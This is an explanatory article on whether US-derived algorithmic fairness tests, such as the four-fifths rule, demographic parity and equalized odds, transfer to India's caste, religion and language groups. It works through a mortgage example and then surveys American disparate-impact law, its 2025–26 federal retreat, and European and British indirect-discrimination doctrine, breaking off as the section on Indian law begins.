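# Transferring algorithmic fairness tests from United States law to other societies

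## What a fairness test contains and which groups it compares

An algorithmic fairness test checks whether an automated decision system, such as a program that scores borrowers or ranks job applicants, treats groups of people equally. The tester sorts people into groups and compares how often each group gets a good result or suffers a mistake. Companies, regulators and researchers run such tests on systems for lending, hiring, policing and welfare.

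Most of the common fairness tests were developed in the United States. They usually compare groups by race and sex, the categories of American public debate, and much of their vocabulary comes from American anti-discrimination law. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) reviewed the 138 papers from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAccT, the field's main conference. Only a handful mentioned a non-Western country, and only one, on predictive policing in New Delhi, dealt with such a country in substance.

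A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, caste or religion, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. Countries differ in which attributes they protect, whether anyone records them, and what an organisation may do about a gap between groups. So a test that makes sense for a bank in the United States may rest on facts that do not hold in India. India is the most studied case because caste, religion, language and region all divide people there, and the country has its own law on caste disadvantage.

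### The parts of a test

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give the example of an invented bank that receives more mortgage applications than its staff can examine. A model predicts which applicants will repay on time, and the staff examine only those applicants.

The decision here is preselection, and the favourable outcome is passing it. The bank's records divide applicants into people new to the housing market and the experienced workforce. Bargh and colleagues call the first group the young workforce and treat it as the protected group. The comparison population is the 8,000 applicants in the bank's test data. To complete the test, someone has to choose a measure, a formula that turns the counts into a number, and a threshold, the value at which the gap is considered too large.

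People can dispute every one of these parts. In a fraud-detection system, the people the model selects are worse off, so the favourable outcome is not being selected. The comparison population is harder to choose. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women who apply to be firefighters in Brooklyn. A tester could compare the proportion of women among those firefighters with that in the population of Brooklyn, which they serve, or of all New York City, from which they come. The bank has a similar choice. If its branches discourage young people from applying, a test on applicants alone will miss this.

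The most familiar threshold is 0.8, from the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American enforcement agencies use in employment. Programmers often call the ratio it applies to "disparate impact", confusing it with the American legal doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another, even without proof of intent. A low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

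### Three measures on one table

Suppose the bank's model produces these results, which are one of the cases that Bargh and colleagues work through.

| | Experienced workforce | Young workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Repayers whom the model preselects | 1,400 | 140 |
| Repayers whom the model rejects | 600 | 60 |
| Non-repayers whom the model preselects | 1,200 | 540 |
| Non-repayers whom the model rejects | 2,800 | 1,260 |

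A group's selection rate, q, is the fraction of its applicants who are selected. The rate is q₀ = (1,400 + 1,200) / 6,000 = 43.3% for the experienced group and q₁ = (140 + 540) / 2,000 = 34% for the young group.

The impact ratio divides the protected group's selection rate by that of the comparison group:

impact ratio = q₁ / q₀ = 0.34 / 0.433 = 0.78

That is just under 0.8, so the model falls foul of the four-fifths rule.

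Demographic parity is the requirement that the two rates be equal:

q₁ = q₀

The two rates differ by 9.3 percentage points, and the model fails here too. Both measures use the same two rates, and an impact ratio of 1 is demographic parity. But the measures can give very different impressions. If a scholarship goes to 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only one percentage point, while the ratio is 0.5.

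Equalized odds brings in what people actually did. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of repayers whom the model preselects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of non-repayers whom it preselects. Equalized odds requires both to match across groups:

TPR₁ = TPR₀ and FPR₁ = FPR₀

The model passes the test with no gap between the two groups. Among repayers, it approves 1,400 of 2,000 experienced applicants and 140 of 200 young ones, which is 70% of each group. Among non-repayers, it approves 1,200 of 4,000 experienced applicants and 540 of 1,800 young ones, which is 30% of each group.

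The same predictions therefore fail the four-fifths rule and demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds. Watkins and colleagues point out that the impact ratio also changes if the tester counts unfavourable outcomes instead of favourable ones. The bank rejects 56.7% of experienced applicants and 66% of young ones. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.86, which is above the 0.8 cut-off, even though no applicant's result has changed.

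### Why the measures conflict

The cause lies in the repayment rates. In the experienced group 2,000 of 6,000 people repay on time, or 33.3%; in the young group 200 of 2,000 do, or 10%. Statisticians call these figures base rates. Write p for a group's base rate. The people who get through are the repayers whom the model recognises plus the non-repayers whom it lets in by mistake, so

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

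Now suppose that equalized odds holds, so that TPR and FPR are the same for both groups. Subtract one group's equation from the other's and most of the terms cancel:

q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

With the bank's numbers, this is 0.233 × 0.4 = 0.093, the 9.3-point gap found earlier. The right-hand side is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or TPR equals FPR, which means the model preselects non-repayers as readily as repayers and is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues prove this as a theorem and include the lottery among their cases. A model that preselects 30% of both repayers and non-repayers satisfies all the measures at once but gives the bank no information about who will repay.

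The equation implies that the gap in selection rates grows as the model gets better at distinguishing repayers from non-repayers. A perfect model would select 33.3% of the experienced group and 10% of the young group, for an impact ratio of 0.30.

The bank could force equal selection rates instead. In another of Bargh and colleagues' cases, it preselects 30% of each group, which makes the impact ratio 1, and still lets through 70% of repayers in each. To do this, it cuts the number of non-repayers it lets through from 1,200 to 400 among experienced applicants, but only from 540 to 460 among young ones. The false-positive rates are then 10% for experienced applicants and 25.6% for young ones. Bargh and colleagues describe this as favouritism towards the young group. That seems right if preselection is a benefit, but it may not benefit a person who takes on a mortgage and defaults.

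In the original table, preselection also means something different for each group, even though the error rates match. Of the applicants whom the model preselects, 54% of the experienced ones repay, compared with 21% of the young ones. A similar conflict arose in the American dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers designed its predictions to be equally reliable across groups, but it wrongly flagged African American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that several fairness measures cannot all be satisfied at once when base rates differ, except under narrow conditions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) concludes that a study reporting only one measure can hide the trade-off.

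Choosing between the measures takes more than arithmetic, because much depends on why the base rates differ and whether anyone has measured them properly. Bargh and colleagues suppose that young people repay less often because their incomes are lower and less stable. If past exclusion had caused those low incomes, equal error rates would carry its effects into the next round of mortgages. A real bank also sees repayment only among the people it lent to, so it does not know how many of those it refused would have repaid. The problem is worse in hiring, where the record of who was a "good" candidate may only reflect what earlier managers liked. Sariola and colleagues (2026), whose result the same paper cites, adjusted hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

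Demographic parity avoids this difficulty because it needs no record of who repaid, which makes it attractive where outcome data are poor. But its usefulness then depends heavily on how the groups and the population are defined, and in India both definitions need some explanation.

### Caste, tribe and the legal categories

Caste is a ranked social identity that people inherit, and Indians have traditionally married within their caste. The caste system is made up of thousands of local communities called jatis. Pew Research Center's *Measuring caste in India* reports that 98% of Indians, Hindu or not, identify with a caste.

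Dalit is a name for communities historically treated as untouchable. Sambasivan and colleagues translate the word as "broken men" and describe Dalits as living within the social hierarchy but outside its caste categories. Adivasi is a name for India's indigenous peoples.

Indian law recognises disadvantaged groups as Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, and provides reservations for them (quotas of public posts, university seats or elected offices). Surveys put everyone else in the General Category. Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are named after the official schedules, or lists, that include them, which vary from state to state. *Scheduled Caste (SC) & Scheduled Tribe (ST)*, a presentation by the head of the census (Chandramouli, 2013), reports that in 2011 these schedules listed 1,241 groups as Scheduled Castes and 705 as Scheduled Tribes.

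The legal category "Scheduled Caste" can often stand in for "Dalit", but it includes only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. Buddhists have been eligible on equal terms only since 1990, according to the Census of India. The category excludes Christians from Dalit families, though 33% of Christians in Pew's survey called themselves Scheduled Caste. A fairness test that uses the legal category will therefore place Dalit Christians in the comparison group, alongside the castes that have looked down on them.

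Other Backward Classes are even harder to define. Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, explains that the term refers to an administrative category, not a particular caste. The constitution uses the phrase socially and educationally backward "classes", and officials decide which communities qualify. A national commission keeps a central list organized by state, while the states keep their own lists for state purposes. Anyone testing a system's effect on this category has to say which list the test uses.

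### Religion, language and region

Religious categories are also disputed, though they look simpler because the census has long published six named religions and a residual category. Several tribal organisations object to having their traditions classed under Hinduism and want a separate identity in the census, according to National Herald's *Census portal drops 287-names in 'Other religion' list after media reports*.

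The size of a language group can depend greatly on who defines it. According to the Census of India's *Language* (2018), Indians gave census-takers 19,569 names for their mother tongues in 2011, which officials reduced to 121 languages. Hindi was the largest, with 528 million speakers, or 43.6% of the population. That total includes 51 million people who answered Bhojpuri and 26 million who answered Rajasthani. Only 322 million people, about 27% of the population, answered "Hindi". A speech-recognition system could work well for them and badly for Bhojpuri speakers, and a fairness test that used the census's language groups might not reveal the difference.

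Region, in practice usually the state, overlaps with all the other categories. Hindi is the mother tongue of 94% of people in Uttar Pradesh, in the north, and of about 0.5% in Tamil Nadu, in the south. Language can therefore act as a proxy for region. A proxy is a recorded feature that reveals or stands in for a protected attribute. The legal categories vary as sharply between states. Chandramouli gives the Scheduled Caste share as 31.9% in Punjab and 0.1% in Mizoram, while Scheduled Tribes make up 94.4% of Mizoram and 0.6% of Uttar Pradesh. Few states match the national average, so a bank with most of its branches in Punjab should not expect its applicants to match it.

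### Population shares, counted and estimated

The 2011 figures below are census counts, with those for religion taken from a Zee News report. The 2019–20 figures are estimates from a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 30,000 adults. Pew includes Brahmins, traditionally the priestly caste, in the General Category and estimates that they make up 4% of the population.

| Group | Share | Date | Kind of figure |
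|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes | 16.6% | 2011 | Count |
| Scheduled Castes | 25% | 2019–20 | Estimate |
| Scheduled Tribes | 8.6% | 2011 | Count |
| Scheduled Tribes | 9% | 2019–20 | Estimate |
| Other Backward Classes | 35% | 2019–20 | Estimate |
| General Category | 30% | 2019–20 | Estimate |
| Hindus | 79.8% | 2011 | Count |
| Muslims | 14.2% | 2011 | Count |
| Christians | 2.3% | 2011 | Count |
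| Sikhs | 1.7% | 2011 | Count |
| Buddhists | 0.7% | 2011 | Count |
| Jains | 0.4% | 2011 | Count |
| Hindi speakers, with the mother tongues grouped under Hindi | 43.6% | 2011 | Count |
| Bengali speakers | 8.0% | 2011 | Count |
| Marathi speakers | 6.9% | 2011 | Count |
| Telugu speakers | 6.7% | 2011 | Count |
| Tamil speakers | 5.7% | 2011 | Count |

The two figures for Scheduled Castes are more than eight percentage points apart. Pew Research Center offers two reasons. The survey asked people of every religion, and it accepted their answers, whereas census-takers matched each caste name to an official list. Including every religion can explain only a small part of the gap. In the survey, 4% of Muslims and 33% of Christians identified as Scheduled Caste, which adds little more than one point given the size of those religions. Most of the gap must come from the name matching, changes since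 2011 or the survey's sampling.

The source of the population figure can decide whether a lender passes a fairness test. Suppose a lender makes 16.6% of its loans to Scheduled Caste borrowers, and a tester who has no data on applicants compares borrowers with the whole population. The lender passes easily if the tester uses the census share, which gives an impact ratio of 1, but fails badly with the survey share, which gives a ratio of about 0.60.

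India has no official count of Other Backward Classes. The last census to record every caste was in 1931, and the government never released the caste data from a separate survey in 2011, according to The New Indian Express's *India to record caste data in Census after nearly a century-long gap*. Census-takers for a new count began going door to door in Uttar Pradesh on 1 December 2026, and most of the country follows between 25 January and 28 February 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Census 2027 Phase 2 in UP*.

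However, the new census may not produce usable groups. For people outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, the census-taker writes down whatever caste the person names. In *Census 2027* (Ranjan 2026), Pronab Sen, India's former chief statistician, says there are over 4 million castes and sub-castes and recalls that statisticians could not sort the 2011 answers into meaningful totals. Sen would have preferred four boxes to tick, which would give clean totals but hide the differences between jatis.

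### What a tester assumes when moving a test

Suppose someone uses the bank's test in India and replaces the two age groups with castes. The formulas still work, but whether the result means anything depends on five assumptions that an American tester seldom has to state.

1. **The groups are the right ones.** The Scheduled Castes contain more than a thousand communities, and a model can treat the category well on average while it treats one of those communities badly. A Dalit woman may also face a disadvantage that appears neither in the figures for Dalits nor in those for women.

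2. **Someone has recorded who belongs to them.** A lender that has never asked about caste cannot fill in the table. It can try to guess from surnames or postcodes, but then errors in the guess become errors in the test. Sambasivan and colleagues note that Western testers can draw on decades of research into which proxies correspond to which groups.

3. **The comparison is a lawful one.** The law has to cover this attribute, this kind of decision and this kind of organisation, and the tester has to choose a suitable group for the denominator. The four-fifths rule uses the group with the highest selection rate. Watkins and colleagues show that the version common in computer science uses the majority group instead, as if the largest group were always the most advantaged. No caste category is a majority in India, and the largest in Pew's survey is Other Backward Classes. Software that took the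 largest group as its benchmark would measure one disadvantaged category against another.

4. **The law permits a remedy.** The bank could close the gap in its table by setting a lower cut-off score for young applicants. A legal system may forbid that, allow it or, as with reservations, require something like it. If the bank may not use group membership in its decisions at all, the test can reveal a gap that the bank has no direct way to close.

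5. **Someone will act on a failure.** American cities banned or suspended facial recognition after researchers demonstrated its errors. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute this to conditions that they doubt hold in much of the rest of the world: researchers could get at data and test the systems, companies responded to complaints, officials understood the technology, and journalists kept reporting on the harm. Without people in those positions, an impact ratio of 0.6 can sit in a file and change nothing for the applicants behind it.

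## Legal analysis: American disparate-impact law and the ratio taken from it

In American law, a gap between groups is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. The employer or lender can still win by justifying the practice that caused the gap. Programmers took one ratio from that first step and built it into software that people now use far outside American employment law.

### How a disparate-impact case works

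The doctrine comes from Griggs v. Duke Power, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, confined its Black employees to its lowest-paid department until 1965. From that year, when the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, anyone who wanted to leave that department needed a high-school diploma or passing scores on two general tests. The company had never checked whether either requirement predicted good work, and white employees without diplomas were already doing the better-paid jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that an employer may not use a test that disproportionately screens out a protected group unless the employer can show a business necessity for it.

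*EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) reports that white employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet Duke Power's requirements. The Court instead cited census figures showing that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, an impact ratio of 0.35. For the tests, it cited a separate dispute in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed, a ratio of 0.10. Neither pair of figures described Duke Power's own workers, so the founding case lacked the table of applicants that a fairness test now starts from.

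Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991, after a Supreme Court decision two years earlier had made such cases harder to win. It now forms section 703(k) of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. As Paretti sets it out, a case has three stages:

1. The worker identifies a particular employment practice and shows, usually with statistics, that it has a disparate impact.
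2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does not have the adverse impact and that the employer refused to adopt.

A disparate-impact claim can challenge a particular step in a selection process even when the final result favours the group that step disadvantaged. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then chose among those who had passed, and promoted 22.9% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. The overall ratio was 1.70 in favour of Black candidates, so a fairness test applied only to the final decisions would have missed the written test's effect on them. The Supreme Court still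 allowed the claim against the written test, because the people who failed it had lost their chance of promotion, however well others did later.

The worker also has to choose a comparison population, and that choice can decide the case. Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977) was a suit about intentional discrimination, but it relied on the same kind of statistics. The district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the area including the city, but only 5.7% without it. At 15.4%, a district that hired without regard to race would have hired about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall is more than six standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance. At 5.7%, the expected number is about 23, and the shortfall is less than two standard deviations, which could well be chance. The Supreme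 Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which population was right.

Courts have no single statistical test either. Watkins and colleagues name two common ones, the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, which both estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The two occasionally give conflicting results, and the court then has to choose between them based on the facts of the case.

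Acceptable justifications differ by setting. In employment cases, Watkins and colleagues write, the employer has to connect its requirement to the goals of the job. In lending, regulators may ask a bank for evidence that it chose the least discriminatory model that met its business needs. A bank that finds a less discriminatory model has to adopt it and assess it from the beginning. The process ends when the bank can justify any gap that remains.

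American law also limits what an employer may do about a bad ratio. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The Supreme Court acknowledged that this was well below the four-fifths standard, but held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had passed. The Court reasoned that a statistical gap alone was not strong enough evidence that the city would have lost a disparate-impact case.

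### The four-fifths rule as an enforcement aid

Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of what they call adverse impact.

The rule was meant to help officials with limited time decide which employers to look at first. The agencies' questions and answers, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, describe it as a rule of thumb and not a legal definition. A gap too small to fail the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

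Two examples show why the agencies wanted those exceptions. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the impact ratio is 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more often than not. If a bigger employer hires 50% of 20,000 men and 48% of 20,000 women, the ratio is 0.96, which passes, but chance would produce that gap less than once in 10,000. According to Watkins and colleagues, courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule for this reason.

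### From a guideline to a definition

The number entered computer science mainly through a 2015 paper, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues. They defined a data set as having disparate impact if

P(favourable outcome | minority group) / P(favourable outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8

where P(A | B) is the probability of A among people in group B. They also offered a method of altering the data until this was no longer true.

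Watkins and colleagues reconstruct the route from the guideline to this formula as a series of small rewordings, and ask what each one dropped.

| Change in wording | What dropped out |
|---|---|
| A low ratio "defines" disparate impact, where agencies had treated it as evidence | The agency's judgement, and every later stage of the case |
| "Selection" for a job becomes any favourable outcome | The employment setting |
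| "Any race, sex, or ethnic group" becomes an attribute with two values | Separate comparisons for each group |
| "The group with the highest rate" becomes "the majority group" | The link between the denominator and advantage |

They accept the second change as a matter of logic, provided that the outcome is good for the people who receive it, but they find no evidence that the law has adopted the rule outside employment. They reject the other three changes. A last step applies the formula to a particular data set, so whoever assembled the data set has chosen the comparison population, perhaps without knowing it. In Hazelwood, that choice determined whether the shortfall was 47 teachers or 8.

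The formula spread through fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate fairness measures for a model. Watkins and colleagues examined seven in February 2022 and found that six suggested the 80% threshold. The packages with public download figures had more than 600,000 downloads in total. Aequitas, an open-source package, extended the threshold to other measures, so that an audit would "pass" if one group's false-positive rate was between 80% and 125% of another's. No regulation set such a limit on false-positive rates. Another package, Audit-AI, described 0.8 as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforced.

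Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception. It called the measure a "selection rate ratio", suggested no threshold and warned users about moving measures between settings. Even so, Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, had taken 80% from IBM's AI Fairness 360.

### When the majority is not the best-off group

The switch to "the majority group" fails wherever a minority holds the advantage. Suppose that 10,000 people from three groups apply for a scholarship.

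| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to majority | Ratio to highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (majority) | 5,500 | 1,100 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Group B | 2,500 | 1,000 | 40% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Group C | 2,000 | 360 | 18% | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Under the 1978 rule, groups A and C both show adverse impact, with ratios of 0.50 and 0.45. If a tester divides by the majority's rate instead, the lowest ratio is 0.90 and the scholarship passes, even though three-quarters of the applicants belong to groups whose chance is at most half of group B's.

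Reducing the attribute to two values makes the problem worse. Groups B and C together form the "minority", with 1,360 people selected out of 4,500, or 30.2%. This is 1.51 times the majority's rate, so the scholarship now appears to favour minorities, although group C has the lowest selection rate of any group.

Watkins and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to calculate the ratio in both directions and keep the smaller number, as AI Fairness 360 does. Here that gives 0.66, which correctly indicates a disparity but still hides group C within the minority. The better repair is to follow the original wording by dividing each group's rate by the highest rate and reporting the lowest result. That gives 0.45 and identifies group C. This method is no harder to program, so this particular loss was avoidable.

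The other losses are harder to fix because code cannot determine whether a job requirement is necessary or which population a court would accept for comparison. Watkins and colleagues therefore want computer scientists to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact."

### Whether a rough number is still useful

The ratio can still be useful even if nearly all of this criticism is correct. It needs only two counts for each group, and people without statistical training can follow it. An agency that oversees thousands of employers needs some way to decide which to examine first. New York City's law on automated hiring tools uses the ratio in this limited way. It requires employers to publish impact ratios from an independent audit, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, but it sets no minimum ratio.

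The defence works if a low ratio leads to an investigation and a high one does not rule one out. Federal officials could demand an employer's records and had a body of law to apply to them. A developer who runs a toolkit alone may have neither, and is then likely to stop checking for unfairness after a "pass" at 0.81. There is also little reason to use the threshold in a new setting, since nobody derived 0.8 from studies of loans, welfare payments, university places or the usual size of caste gaps.

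Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this mistake the "portability trap" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. People fall into it when they reuse a solution designed for one social setting in another, where it may mislead or do harm. The paper traces the habit to the training of programmers, who learn to value code that works on any data. A sorting routine can work on both names and prices, but a fairness measure has to suit its setting, because what people owe each other in hiring differs from what they owe each other in a bail hearing, and courts in different places have different concerns even about the same decision. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, two of the paper's five authors, had also helped write the 2015 definition.

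Selbst and colleagues focused mostly on moves between American institutions, but Watkins and colleagues note that the toolkits have already spread the ratio to other countries.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

The United States has begun to dismantle federal enforcement of the disparate-impact law from which the ratio comes. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). The order told agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The EEOC then planned to close almost all pending complaints based solely on disparate impact by 30 September 2025, according to an internal memo that Paretti describes. It would give complainants letters allowing them to sue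 on their own.

On 9 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes with federal funding. Those regulations had barred recipients from using methods with a discriminatory effect (Hartz, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*). Other agencies withdrew similar provisions over the following months, and the health department did so in July 2026. On 15 September a federal court in Louisiana also struck down the Justice Department's and the Environmental Protection Agency's versions nationwide (Legal 500, 2026, *Louisiana District Court Vacates Nationwide Environmental Justice Disparate Impact Regulations*). The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under such regulations, so nobody else can enforce them when the agencies stop.

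In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule did not change the Fair Housing Act, which also applies to mortgage lenders. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

The most direct attack on the doctrine came on 9 June 2026, in an opinion the EEOC had requested from the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch. The office concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were unconstitutional as officials currently interpreted and applied them. It reasoned that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids.

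The office would keep the doctrine only to uncover probable intentional discrimination. Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) summarises three limits the office set. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. A worker would have to show, from the start of the case, that the specific practice caused the gap and that outside conditions did not. The worker would also have to identify an equally effective alternative. The statute already requires this last step of workers, but the Guidelines had expected employers to look for alternatives too.

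The first limit would change the most. The office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related. Duke Power used both kinds of requirement, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that they related to its jobs.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the opinion in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, that the office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that the opinion ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions upholding the standard. The office's worry has some basis in Ricci, where a city reacted to a racial gap by discarding an exam. But the Court limited what the city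 could do about the gap and left the disparate-impact provisions standing. The office's opinion does not bind courts.

Federal agencies are now withdrawing the Guidelines. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its regulations on 31 July 2026, and the Labor Department's withdrawal of its own version took effect on 26 October. The EEOC's version still covers private employers, but on 16 October the EEOC sent a final rule withdrawing that version's "interpretive" parts to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to National Law Review (2026). The text of the final rule is not yet public, but those parts probably include the guidance on adverse impact, which contains the four-fifths rule. The EEOC had projected that it would publish the final rule in November and that the rule would take effect in January 2027. As of 5 December 2026, there was no report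 that it had been published.

Two other proposals would affect the data that fairness tests rely on. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines' requirements that employers keep data allowing analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. On 9 November it also sent for review a rule that would end the EEO-1 report, in which private employers with at least 100 workers give their numbers by race, sex and type of job. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reports that the rule was still unpublished on 4 December. If both proposals take effect, American testers may have as few group records as Indian testers do.

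### What remains in force in the United States

Title VII has not changed, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in federal court, and an employer whose test produces a gap must still justify it. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that withdrawing the Guidelines does not remove employers' liability for disparate impact, but does remove the protection of a recognised way to show that a test is valid.

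State law also remains in force, and some states are strengthening theirs. National Law Review reports that fourteen state attorneys general have issued joint guidance that disparate impact is still enforceable. New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from 1 June 2027 its statute will cover disparate impact in employment more broadly. In a December 2025 order, the president asserted federal authority over AI regulation, which may lead to disputes about how far such state rules can go.

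Federal agencies now treat unexplained statistical gaps as possible evidence of intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). An impact ratio of 0.6 could therefore still lead to federal action against an employer, but under a theory that requires proof of intent.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

European Union and British law have a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination, a term Indian courts also use. Under the EU's directives, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people with a protected attribute at a "particular disadvantage", unless the organisation can justify it. Britain's Equality Act 2010 follows the same pattern, and neither the directives nor the Act sets a numerical threshold.

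A British dispute over unfair dismissal shows that a gap between groups can count in law even when it would pass the four-fifths test. Employees could bring a claim only after two years in the job, and in 1985 77.4% of men met this condition, compared with 68.9% of women. The ratio is 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. In 1999 the European Court of Justice doubted that the gap was large enough on its face, but held that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by a majority in 2000 that this gap counted, but upheld the two-year rule because the government had justified it.

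In Europe, the justification for a practice must meet a test of proportionality. The organisation must have a legitimate aim, and its method must serve that aim without going further than necessary. In 2015 the European Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district and about 1.7 metres up elsewhere. The Court accepted preventing tampering as a legitimate aim, but the national court still had to ask whether other measures would have worked, and whether the insult and inconvenience to everyone in the district outweighed the benefit. A method that was merely convenient for the company would fail this test but could satisfy the standard that the Office of Legal Counsel proposes.

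British courts also require claimants to prove less about causation. In Essop v Home Office (2017), ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, but not why it existed. The ruling matters for machine learning because even a model's developers may not know why it scores one group lower.

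In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) examined European case law and found no consistent method for choosing groups, measuring a gap or deciding when it is too large. Judges often relied on intuition or common sense. Wachter and colleagues regard much of this flexibility as deliberate, since it lets courts respond to each case, but it gives developers no fixed rule to program. They propose that developers supply a standard measure, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence and leave the verdict to the courts.

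The measure compares a group's share of the people who were refused with its share of those who were accepted. In the mortgage example from the previous section, young people make up 28.0% of the applicants whom the bank rejects and 20.7% of those whom it preselects, so there is a disparity. The tester then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose the bank's applicants divide by income like this:

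| | Experienced workforce preselected | Young workforce preselected |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Lower income | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 480 of 1,600 (30%) |

The totals are the same as before, but within each income band the two groups have equal chances, so the disparity disappears. The original gap arises entirely because 80% of the young applicants have lower incomes, compared with a third of the experienced ones. Whether this clears the bank depends on whether it is legitimate to hold income constant. If past discrimination kept a group's incomes low, conditioning on income hides the effects of that discrimination. The calculation cannot show whether income is a legitimate condition, and Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of conditions to judges and regulators.

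Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) are more doubtful about turning the law into fairness measures. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, they compare well-known examples of algorithmic bias with decisions of the European Court of Justice. They find that both the measures and the Court's reasoning rest on moral assumptions that programmers and judges usually leave unstated. Equal selection rates and equal error rates reflect different ideas of what people deserve, and satisfying either does not establish that a system is lawful. Remedies can also cause legal trouble, because a European court may treat setting a different cut-off for each ethnic group as direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination.

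Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) try to formalise British law anyway, in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*. They argue that most fairness measures fail to separate, as a court would, real differences between groups in the outcome a lender is predicting from the model's errors in predicting it. Their measure, conditional estimation parity, compares those errors across groups among people with the same legitimate characteristics. On this view, a lender is more at fault if its model underestimates how often a group repays than if it correctly estimates a lower rate. This is closer than a fixed ratio to how a British judge would approach the case, but it requires an estimate of the true repayment rate for everyone, including applicants the lender refused.

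## Legal analysis: what Indian equality law requires

India's protection against discrimination comes mainly from its constitution, which restrains the state. India has no equivalent of the general statutes in the United States and Britain, which also bind private employers and lenders. An Indian tester therefore has to check whether equality law covers an organisation before asking whether a gap between castes is unlawful.

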